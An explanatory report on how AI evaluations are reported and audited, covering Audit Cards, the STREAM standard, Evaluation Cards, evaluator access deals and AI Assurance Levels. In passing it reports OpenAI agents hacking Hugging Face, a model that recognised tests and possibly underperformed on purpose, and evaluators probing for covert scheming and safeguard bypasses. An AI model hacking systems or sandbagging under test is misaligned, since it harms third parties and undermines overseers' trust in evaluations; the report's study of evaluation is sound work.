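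The 25 papers scored in *Audit Cards* support some parts of the card much better than others. Of these, 23 make stating assumptions a central argument, but only 12 recommend reporting access at all, and 11 recommend reporting anything on integrity. The case for reporting access and integrity therefore rests more on argument than on agreement in the field. That argument is good because an evaluator who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be gentle, and one who signed a restrictive contract may have to leave things out. The interviews add a practical reason, as several experts said that people currently judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and past work, which will get harder as more firms enter the market.

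### Twenty evaluation reports

The researchers also used the card to score 20 reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025. For each item, a report got 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account.

| Part of the card | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What | 1.25 |
| How | 1.15 |
| Justification | 1.10 |
| Review | 1.10 |
| Who | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
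| Access | 0.35 |
| Integrity | 0.15 |
| All nine | 0.86 |

None of the 20 reports gave conditions under which its findings would expire. Only seven described the evaluators' access or resources, and none did so fully. The review score of 1.10 is slightly inflated because that item also covers qualities such as a clear summary and defined terms. Only four reports mentioned peer review or a quality check before publication.

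These scores rate the reports, not the quality of the audits. An evaluator who wrote that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for that item, while an excellent test with a three-line write-up would score close to zero. The scale is also coarse and counts every item equally, so a report can score well overall even if it omits who paid for the audit.

The integrity score is the most worrying. Only three reports scored above zero, all from developers (two from Google and one from Cohere). These mostly described contracts with the people who provided the human comparison, not with the evaluators. All seven reports by outside evaluators scored zero, although their readers have the most reason to ask about payment and contracts. Overall, the outside evaluators did somewhat better, averaging about 0.98 against 0.80 for the developers.

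The researchers then checked whether 21 governance frameworks, including laws, international declarations and company policies, required or recommended reporting each item. Only the EU's rules and the *International AI Safety Report* covered access; none of the six company policies did. The researchers counted eight frameworks as covering integrity, which is probably generous. They included the EU's rules, but according to the paper's appendix, the draft Code of Practice at the time required checks for conflicts of interest without requiring developers to disclose them in the model report.

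Both surveys describe reporting before anyone could have used an audit card, so they can serve as a baseline. Scoring a similar set of 2026 reports would show whether reporting has improved, but not whether audit cards caused the improvement.

### A card for one test in 2026

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested two pre-release versions (checkpoints) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It did not publish an audit card, but its report contains enough information to fill in much of one. The last column gives rough scores on the 0-to-2 scale.

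| Part of the card | What SecureBio reported | What it left blank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Three experts with PhDs and 36 years of laboratory experience between them did the manual testing; their fields | Who ran the automated tests | 2 |
| What | Two checkpoints, with most tests on the later one; knowledge, practical tasks and refusals | What would make the findings out of date; plans to repeat the test | 1 |
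| How | Question sets, tasks, number of runs, refusal rates, comparison with human experts | Little | 2 |
| Access | 2 to 9 April, with the biological content filter off; about 22 hours of manual testing | Computing budget; any internal documents received; any requests that OpenAI refused | 1 |
| Integrity | Nothing | How OpenAI chose SecureBio; payment; contract; any right to edit or block the report | 0 |
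| Review | A summary of the results | Who checked the report before publication | 1 |
| Justification | Why several of the tests matter for biosecurity | Reasons for the time limit and the choice of checkpoint | 1 |
| Assumptions | A few, mostly implied | How test scores translate into real-world danger | 1 |
| Limitations | No systematic attempt to get round the safeguards; refusals left little data on some tasks | Little | 2 |

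The average is 1.22, well above the survey's 0.86. A stricter reader who took one point off each of the who, how and limitations scores would get 0.89, so one scorer's judgment can move a report from well above the survey average to close to it.

Details in the access row can change how readers interpret a result. On a set of prompts that a model should refuse, OpenAI's later checkpoint refused fewer than GPT-5.4 did. But GPT-5.4's refusals included requests blocked by a safety filter, and the later checkpoint ran without that filter, so the difference doesn't by itself show that OpenAI had made its new model less safe. SecureBio pointed out the missing filter and drew no conclusion about how the model would behave after release.

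The length of the test matters too. SecureBio had six weekdays, compared with the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. That was probably enough time to run question sets it had already built, including a virology test on which the model beat every human expert who had taken it. It was much less adequate for finding ways around the safeguards, and SecureBio wrote that it did not know whether these would withstand a highly motivated user.

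The blank integrity row makes the qualitative findings harder to judge. A right to edit the report would be less likely to affect a test score of 52.0% than a sentence such as the one on how regularly the models steered risky questions towards safer answers. Readers can't tell whether SecureBio had complete freedom. With another company, Anthropic, SecureBio needs permission to publish its reviews, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

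### Evaluators inside the companies

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. They first had two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. They disclosed this in their report, so readers could allow for it.

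In October Anthropic gave a METR team access close to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but outside evaluators can study that material and publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly what kind of information is missing and whether it agrees with the redaction.

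OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In September, OpenAI had set out principles for assessors that included time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.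 A delay can be sensible if a finding would help attackers, but it also lets a company announce a problem and its fix at the same time.

| Evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with tools broadly like those of the company's risk teams | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design |
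| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models and training data; employees whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | As for Apollo, and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

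Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics think the agreements fall well short. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complains that nobody can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so employees are unlikely to raise doubts about a test this way. Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the groups examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that Altman's promise remains unmet but welcomes the agreements because the evaluators are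 credible and nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The best disclosure so far comes from an assessor, Transluce, whose *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* resembles the access and integrity rows of an audit card. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. OpenAI decides on requests for further access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It will send its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the conditions and limits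 of its work, which Apollo regards as essential. These disclosures are not yet evidence that the evaluations will be good, because Transluce's team was due to start only in early December.

### Standards and official guidance

Transluce will record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. So there is at least a standard for outside evaluations in general, even if OpenAI is right that none exists for embedded ones. AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions", according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and one of these is enough technical access to assess the characteristics under test. That is a sensible rule but it leaves room for argument, because a developer and an evaluator can disagree about what is enough. Charnock and colleagues make the same complaint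 about the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access without spelling it out. They propose three levels:

- AL1: evaluators can send the model prompts and read the answers, and get minimal information about it
- AL2: they also see some of its internal workings and get substantial information
- AL3: they have full access, including the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information

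A single label like this would make the access row of a card much easier to compare between reports. It would not cover how much time auditors had, which is separate from the depth of their access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Governments have also started to agree on advice for evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) includes the EU and nine countries, among them Canada, Britain and the United States. In July it issued its first best-practice document for third-party evaluators. CAISI (2026), the American member, had reported a preliminary consensus after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and noted that it reflected much of CAISI's own work, such as its draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. UK AISI expects the shared advice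 to make evaluations more comparable. This is plausible, but it depends on how many evaluators follow the advice, and New York's impact ratios show that a common report format is not enough to make results comparable.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, is more cautious. It accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, add independence and supply missing expertise, but recommends them "where appropriate". In practice, this lets the company making the claims decide whether to have them assessed.

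### Objections to audit cards

*Audit Cards* acknowledges that the form adds work for evaluators who are already short of time, especially small ones. If each of the 70 or so questions took ten minutes, a card would take about 12 hours, more than half the time that SecureBio's experts spent on manual testing. That is probably the worst case, because many questions don't apply to every test and a group can reuse its answers on staff and contracts. The rows that reports most often omit are also among the quickest to fill in, since evaluators know who paid them and how long they had.

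A card can also contain false statements that no reader can check. *Audit Cards* replies that other fields have the same problem and handle it through formal scrutiny and occasional lawsuits, and that an explicit statement is a first step. This is only partly convincing, because a false written statement does more damage to its author than silence only if somebody eventually investigates.

Confidentiality is the hardest problem. Evaluators can redact a card, but the hidden part may be the one that matters. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, it asked the company to fill in an "assurance checklist" to confirm the assumptions its review most depended on. METR could not publish the answers, so readers know that Anthropic received the questions but have to trust METR about the rest.

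### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues argued in January 2026 that better public disclosure cannot solve this problem. Many details that bear on safety are confidential for good reasons and need an expert to interpret them, and companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. They want outside auditors to verify companies' claims using confidential information and then publish conclusions, as financial auditors do. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a conclusion deserves given the depth of the audit.

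| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through its programming interface; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months or more | Some model internals, full safety cases, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
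| AAL-3 | Several years | Everything, with authority to look into any concern | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They think the two highest levels are not yet feasible and that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

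The main reason for going beyond AAL-1 is that a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the company. An auditor might find that the public chatbot has good safeguards, while an internal version that the auditor didn't test has broader permissions and weaker safeguards. For example, a test of the public ChatGPT would not have covered the agents that carried out the Hugging Face attack.

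By these definitions, Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI look like AAL-1, although the safety documentation it will read is more typical of AAL-2. METR's access at Anthropic is closer to AAL-2, and could exceed it if the access lasts for years and METR can examine whatever it chooses. An audit card that stated the level would save readers from having to infer it.

As auditors see more confidential material, the public can check less of the evidence and has to rely more on the auditor, so the card's integrity row becomes more important. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and, at AAL-3 and above, payment from someone other than the audited company. Their paper has a similar conflict of interest, because several of its more than 40 contributors work for groups that carry out such assessments,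 including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

An unpaid auditor can still depend on the company it audits. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment with broader access, and OpenAI will decide how much Transluce sees.

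## STREAM: a reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests

Audit cards record who tested a model and with what access. STREAM, a standard published in August 2025, covers the details of the test itself. It applies to benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, such as a set of questions about failed laboratory experiments. Developers use these dangerous-capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and cite the results in model reports as evidence about the model's risks.

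In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that model reports often leave out basic facts about how the developer ran dangerous-capability tests. They point to reporting guidelines in medicine as a model for fixing this. The three lead authors each extended an earlier checklist by a co-author, Luca Righetti. They then merged their drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

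### The six categories

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point for also including further details.

| Category (number of criteria) | One of its criteria | Minimum | Full point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | What would a given score show? | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability | The score ranges, the reasons for them, and whether the developer set them before the test |
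| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Did the human markers agree? | Whether agreement was high | A statistic such as kappa |
| Model elicitation (3) | Which safeguards were active? | The safeguards, and whether testers tried to get round them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't |
| Model performance (3) | How uncertain is the score? | A measure such as a 95% confidence interval | The number of test runs as well |
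| Baseline performance (5) | Which people took the test for comparison? | Their number and qualifications | How the testers recruited them |
| Results interpretation (5) | How long did the safety team have to consider the results before release? | A general statement | A rough figure, such as ten days |

A report scores 1 for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 otherwise. Extra detail can't make up for a missing minimum requirement, so a report can say quite a lot about a topic and still score 0. McCaslin and colleagues think a report has to satisfy every criterion before outsiders can properly check its tests.

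Information counts only if it is in the model report itself. If the paper introducing a test gives expert scores, the developer has to repeat them. Readers can then find everything in one place, but a report may score low because the developer didn't copy a public number, not because it kept something secret.

Like audit card scores, STREAM scores measure only the reporting, and a developer can get full marks on a few criteria without doing the work they cover. For example, a developer that ran no tests under other conditions, such as with and without safeguards, can earn the point for that criterion by explaining why. Other criteria might improve testing indirectly. A company that has to publish how many days its safety team had might allow more time to avoid embarrassment. This is plausible, but there is no evidence yet that it happens.

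### Withholding hazardous details

Some of the details, such as a test question about a dangerous pathogen or a method for getting round safeguards, could help an attacker. STREAM lets a developer leave these out of the public report without losing points if it shares them with an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute. The developer must state in the report that it has done this and include a statement from the third party about the withheld information. Developers can also publish a question with the sensitive words blacked out, which still shows readers roughly how difficult the test is.

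Readers of such a statement have to trust the third party, as with METR's confidential checklist for Anthropic. An institute might confirm only that it received a description of the elicitation, or it might confirm that it studied the description and found the methods as good as any it knows. The second confirmation is much more informative, but STREAM doesn't clearly require it.

The rule also depends on a third party being involved. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1 cited outside testing by METR. But *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of that report, found no sign that anyone independent had checked the conclusions on chemical and biological weapons, and called this "highly concerning". The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the public evidence. They also noted that such a check is possible, since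 SecureBio had done one on an earlier Anthropic risk report.

Sometimes the developer doesn't have the details of a test either. SecureBio withholds the solutions to its private tests from the companies whose models it tests, so that nobody can train a model on them. A company that used such a test could not publish a sample question with its official answer. STREAM suggests that outside evaluators fill in the parts of the report they know best, which would let SecureBio choose an example that is safe to publish.

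### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, voting in a few cases. Because time was short, only one analyst scored Gemini before the meeting. The authors sent the scores to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing.

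This is a careful procedure, though the scorers also helped write the standard. They admit that applying it takes some subjective judgment and that reasonable people could disagree with some scores. The paper doesn't report how often the two analysts agreed, though under STREAM developers should report this when people mark a test.

The study counts 23 of the 28 criteria because some are alternatives. Three apply if people mark the answers and another three if a model does. Three apply if the developer compares the model with people and two others if it doesn't. Counting one set of marking criteria and the larger set of comparison criteria leaves 23 (28 − 3 − 2). Only 19 applied to Gemini's multiple-choice tests, which needed no marker and had no human comparison.

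Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly satisfied by at least one of the three reports, eight of them fully. No report satisfied the other seven, even partly. These totals count a criterion if a single test in any report satisfied it, so they combine the best parts of all three reports and are much higher than the totals for individual tests.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied | Share |
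|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test, a set of laboratory questions | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| o3 | Long written questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its two best-reported tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

Reed and colleagues call the difference between 16 and 11 "low hanging fruit", since a company could reach 16 by copying what its competitors already publish. For instance, Gemini's report gave confidence intervals for a virology test but left out expert scores, while the other two reports gave expert scores but no confidence intervals.

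Companies probably can't meet the seven criteria that nobody satisfied just by copying one another. These include a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic came fairly close on the last because it published a threshold for each test, but it didn't say what combination of results would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI used similar thresholds internally.

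The three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the study doesn't measure whether the standard works. It provides a baseline, probably a high one, because Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or too little to score. The low figure for Gemini doesn't show that Google tested its model less carefully than OpenAI did.

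### How a test's format hid progress

SecureBio's virology test covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. It has an easier form, in which the model picks the one correct answer, and a harder one, in which it must pick every correct answer and no wrong ones. With five options, a random guess would be right 20% of the time in the easier form and about 3% of the time in the harder form, where there are 31 ways to choose at least one option.

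OpenAI's report on o3 stated that it had used the single-answer form. SecureBio later tested o3 and its predecessor, o1, on the multiple-answer form.

| Form of the test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 59% | 59% |
| Multiple answers | 35% | 44% |

Results on the harder form suggest that o3 was about a quarter better than o1 at this kind of problem, but a reader of OpenAI's report would conclude that it was no better. Reed and colleagues think 59% may have been close to the highest score models could reach on the easier form, which would hide any improvement.

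OpenAI did name the form it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation of the harder one only after the o3 report came out. But the report did not warn that the easier form might be too easy to show a difference between the two models. OpenAI gave readers this sort of help with ProtocolQA, explaining that it had replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. It still used the open-ended version a year later in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model for biology research.

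The o3 report used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the form may not account for the whole difference between the two sets of scores. Chance could also play a part, since the 9-point gap between o1 and o3 would have a margin of error of about 13 points on a test of 100 questions and about 8 points on one of 300. This is why STREAM asks for the number of questions and a confidence interval as well as the score.

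### Human baselines and elicitation

A score of 44% may be alarming or reassuring, depending on how well people do. STREAM therefore asks developers to compare the model with human experts, or to explain why they haven't and offer some other comparison. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model scored 57% on the virology test and experts scored 22%. The experts took the multiple-answer form, on which even o1 scored well above them, at 35%. For safety, o1's lead over experts matters more than whether o3 improved on o1.

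Gemini's report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the report's chart of six tests. Gemini beat the experts on three and scored about the same on the other three. But according to a note under the chart, the experts took a harder form of the virology test than Gemini did, so the virology comparison favors the model.

STREAM also asks how the developer recruited the experts, how much time they had, what tools they could use, and what incentive they had to try hard. If the experts make little effort, the model looks more dangerous than it is. Weak elicitation makes the model look less dangerous than it is, which is probably worse because it could lead a company to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

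The review of the Mythos 5.1 report shows how readers can use this information. In a test on designing RNA sequences, Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours. The model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (short pieces of text). The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and the participants' time at $150 to $250 an hour, or $300 to $750 each. Because Anthropic had published these limits, the reviewers could estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources and ask Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger budget.

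Refusals can distort a score just as much. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers to a 100-question test but refuses 66 of the questions. It would score about 20%, and a reader who didn't know about the refusals would think it knew very little. An attacker who bypassed the safeguards could get about 40 more correct answers. STREAM asks developers to report the safeguards, the attempts to bypass them and, where it matters, how far refusals affected the test.

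### A report from November 2026

There is little public evidence that STREAM has changed model reports. No second version or extension to other risks seems to have appeared. Nobody seems to have published scores for newer reports either, so it is hard to say whether reporting has improved since 2025. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were getting more detailed, but they didn't measure this.

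Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives some idea of current practice. Its biology section describes an exercise in which experts had 16 hours to complete a difficult research task with the model's help. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The table gives rough scores for the passages he quotes on five of STREAM's criteria.

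| Criterion | What Anthropic reported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | No submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility; 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model | 0.5 |
| A comparison point | Markers estimated that the work would take 15 working days without the model, against 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.5 |
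| Uncertainties in interpretation | Teams had serious practical problems, which might reflect the software around the model and not the model's ability | 0.5 |
| Overall conclusion, with evidence | The model doesn't reach the higher danger threshold; it is good at literature review and analysis but judges novelty badly | 0.5 |
| What would have changed the conclusion | No clear answer | 0 |

The total is 2 out of 5. The half points are due more to missing reasons than to missing results. For example, the estimate of 15 working days is about seven times the 16 hours that the teams had. That sounds like a large benefit, but the figure is only an estimate, as are the participants' opinions. A group that attempted the task without the model would have given much better evidence.

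The zero is the most important score. Mowshowitz agrees that the model doesn't cross the threshold, but he wants to know "what kind of higher number" would have done so. He also doubts that Anthropic's method would catch the first model that crosses it. Unless the company commits to an answer in advance, each new model can be slightly better than the last without any of them triggering stronger safeguards. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing an indicative set of results in advance, which a company could still revise if it explained why.

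STREAM also wasn't designed for this exercise. Its first version covers benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on studies in which people work with a model. Conclusions about dangerous capabilities now depend heavily on such studies. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 report found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mostly on the judgment of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. A perfect STREAM score for the benchmarks would have covered the less important part of the evidence.

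*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer reveal anything about new models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hard tasks. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions that every recent model gets right and 20 hard ones. If the last model solved two of the hard questions and a new model solves 10, the total rises only from 82% to 90%. STREAM requires the total but not separate results for the hard questions, so a report could fully meet the standard without showing the fivefold improvement on them.

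McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending STREAM to cyberattacks would be fairly easy, and some of the information already exists. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes one developer's report covering 23 private hacking challenges, simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers, and the tools available to the model. Scorers would need to record which version of a report they used, because developers now edit reports after release. OpenAI changed its report on GPT-6 Astra at least twice in late September 2026, once to explain that it had updated some of the tests.

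A new version would also have to deal with models that recognise tests. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. It also rates the model's biological and chemical abilities as "High", one level below the top. Scores on some of the biology tests fell slightly, and Mowshowitz worries that the model may have underperformed on purpose. None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers whether the model seemed to know that it was being tested. The closest criterion, on notable uncertainties, leaves the developer to decide whether the problem is worth mentioning.

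## Evaluation Cards: a shared database of test results

Reed and colleagues scored model reports against STREAM by hand. Evaluation Cards, a project published in June 2026, automates most of this work. Its software collects published test results, converts them to a common format, and generates pages that show each score and the details missing from its record. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers who study AI evaluation, runs the project.

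*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem it addresses. One source reported that the language model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and another reported 48.8%. The two testers had used different harnesses, the programs that give a model the questions and mark its answers. Readers could not tell this from the scores and learned it from a blog post.

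### The case against forms that people fill in

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) object to manual checklists because they demand a lot of mental effort, make teams repeat work already done for model cards and system cards, and leave the answers in separate documents that are hard to compare. They add that developers have rarely adopted such forms. Anka Reuel also co-authored *Audit Cards*, which contains a long checklist.

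The claim about low uptake is only partly right, since developers on Hugging Face did adopt model cards but left much of them blank. The other two objections hold up better, because a developer who ran a test with a common harness already has a log of the settings, and copying them into a form by hand is slow and can introduce mistakes.

A simpler proposal, *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), came out in November 2025. It surveys recent work, finds lasting weaknesses in the reproducibility, accessibility and governance of evaluation reporting, and proposes a standard Evaluation Disclosure Card to publish with the results. The card needs no database or software, but each evaluator has to fill it in, so it could easily have the same problem as earlier forms. Dhar is also a co-author of the Evaluation Cards paper.

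### One score and its record

Evaluation Cards gets its test results from Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public database that started in February 2026. Each record has up to five parts. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a reported score of 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The table shows what else is in the record that Reuel and colleagues print for this score.

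| Part of the record | What it covers | Entry for this score |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and with what software | Writer, Inc., an outside company, using version 0.3.0 of a harness called wasp |
| Model | Exact model, and how the tester ran it | moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Thinking, served with SGLang |
| Settings | Temperature (how random the answers are), longest answer allowed, and so on | None shown |
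| Result | Questions, metric, scale, score, date | A copy of GPQA Diamond on Hugging Face; accuracy from 0 to 1, higher is better; 0.8434; 18 April 2026 |
| Individual answers (optional) | Each question, answer and mark | None shown |

The record gives the unrounded score behind the 84.3%, which is 0.843434... That equals 167/198, so the model probably got 167 of 198 questions right. The margin of error is therefore about five points either way, and a rival with 81% could be just as good. But nobody could repeat the test exactly from this record, since it doesn't include the temperature or any limit on answer length.

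The software also attaches a description of the benchmark, which a language model wrote from the benchmark's paper and other sources. In this case, it describes the full GPQA set of 448 questions, although the score comes from the smaller Diamond set. The description is accurate about GPQA but could mislead readers about this score.

Three converters turn the logs of widely used harnesses into records, and volunteers have written others for public leaderboards. A record can be incomplete as long as it has a few basic fields. Batzner and colleagues keep conflicting results without deciding which is right, so the database would list both LLaMA scores, each with its harness. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. About 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, and papers often leave out the settings. Averaged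 over the 31 source formats, only 23% of records included the temperature.

### How the four signals work

The Evaluation Cards software first matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It then calculates four signals: two about what the record contains, one about who reported the score, and one about whether reports agree. In the formulas, pop(f) is 1 if field f has an entry and 0 if it is empty.

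- Reproducibility gap = 1 − pop(temperature) × pop(output limit), with three more fields in the product for agents (models that use tools over many steps)
- Completeness = (s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> + … + s<sub>28</sub>) ÷ 28, where s is 1 for a filled field, 0 for an empty one, and a fraction for a field whose parts are only partly filled
- Provenance: developer-only = 1 if every report of the score comes from the model's developer, and 0 otherwise
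- Comparability: divergence = 1 if (highest score − lowest score) ÷ (top of the scale − bottom of the scale) is more than 0.05, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a company reports that its model scored 90% on a reading test and gives the temperature but not the output limit. A university gets 82% for the same model and reports both settings. The company's result has a reproducibility gap because the output limit is missing (1 − 1 × 0 = 1), while the university's has none (1 − 1 × 1 = 0). If the record for the reading test has 12 full fields and one half-filled field, its completeness is 12.5 ÷ 28, or about 45%. The developer-only value is 0 because the university also reported a score. The divergence value is 1 because the scores differ by (90 − 82) ÷ 100 = 0.08.

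The software makes a second comparability check on results that one organisation got with different settings, using the same 5% threshold.

These rules are simple enough to apply to 100,000 results, but they are crude. A result with no reproducibility gap may still be impossible to repeat, because the June rule does not cover the prompts, the random seed or the hardware. The 5% threshold does not account for chance. On a 30-question test, two extra right answers change the score by 6.7 points, enough to trigger a flag. Scores of 95.5% and 99.5% would not trigger a flag, although the lower score means nine times as many errors.

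The paper's formula for divergence between parties is also ambiguous. Taken literally, it groups reports by type (developer, outsider or joint), so it would treat two outside organisations as one party and miss any disagreement between them. But the paper's examples compare individual organisations, so the software probably does too.

### What the June 2026 data showed

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agents, every combination lacked the test plan and the limits on the run.

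Reuel and colleagues argue that missing settings are most common when developers report on their own models. They compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider both reported on the same model and benchmark. On average, outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, compared with 0.0% for developers' records. The exact zero is suspicious because companies do publish some settings in their model reports. Their scores may have reached the database through web pages that list only numbers.

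Median completeness was 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields. This figure is a weaker measure of benchmark documentation than it seems, because many of the fields come from automatically written benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Of the benchmarks with results for OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a description averaged 93% and the rest 11%. The median benchmark had no description. A benchmark with a thorough paper could therefore score 11% because the software had not yet processed it. Erfan and colleagues' tool similarly missed information that was in the model cards.

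For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. That party was usually not the developer, since many results came from leaderboards that test large numbers of models. Developer-only reporting was most common for agents (15.1%) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The low safety figure is only slightly reassuring, because the database contains public scores and companies run some of their most important safety tests in private.

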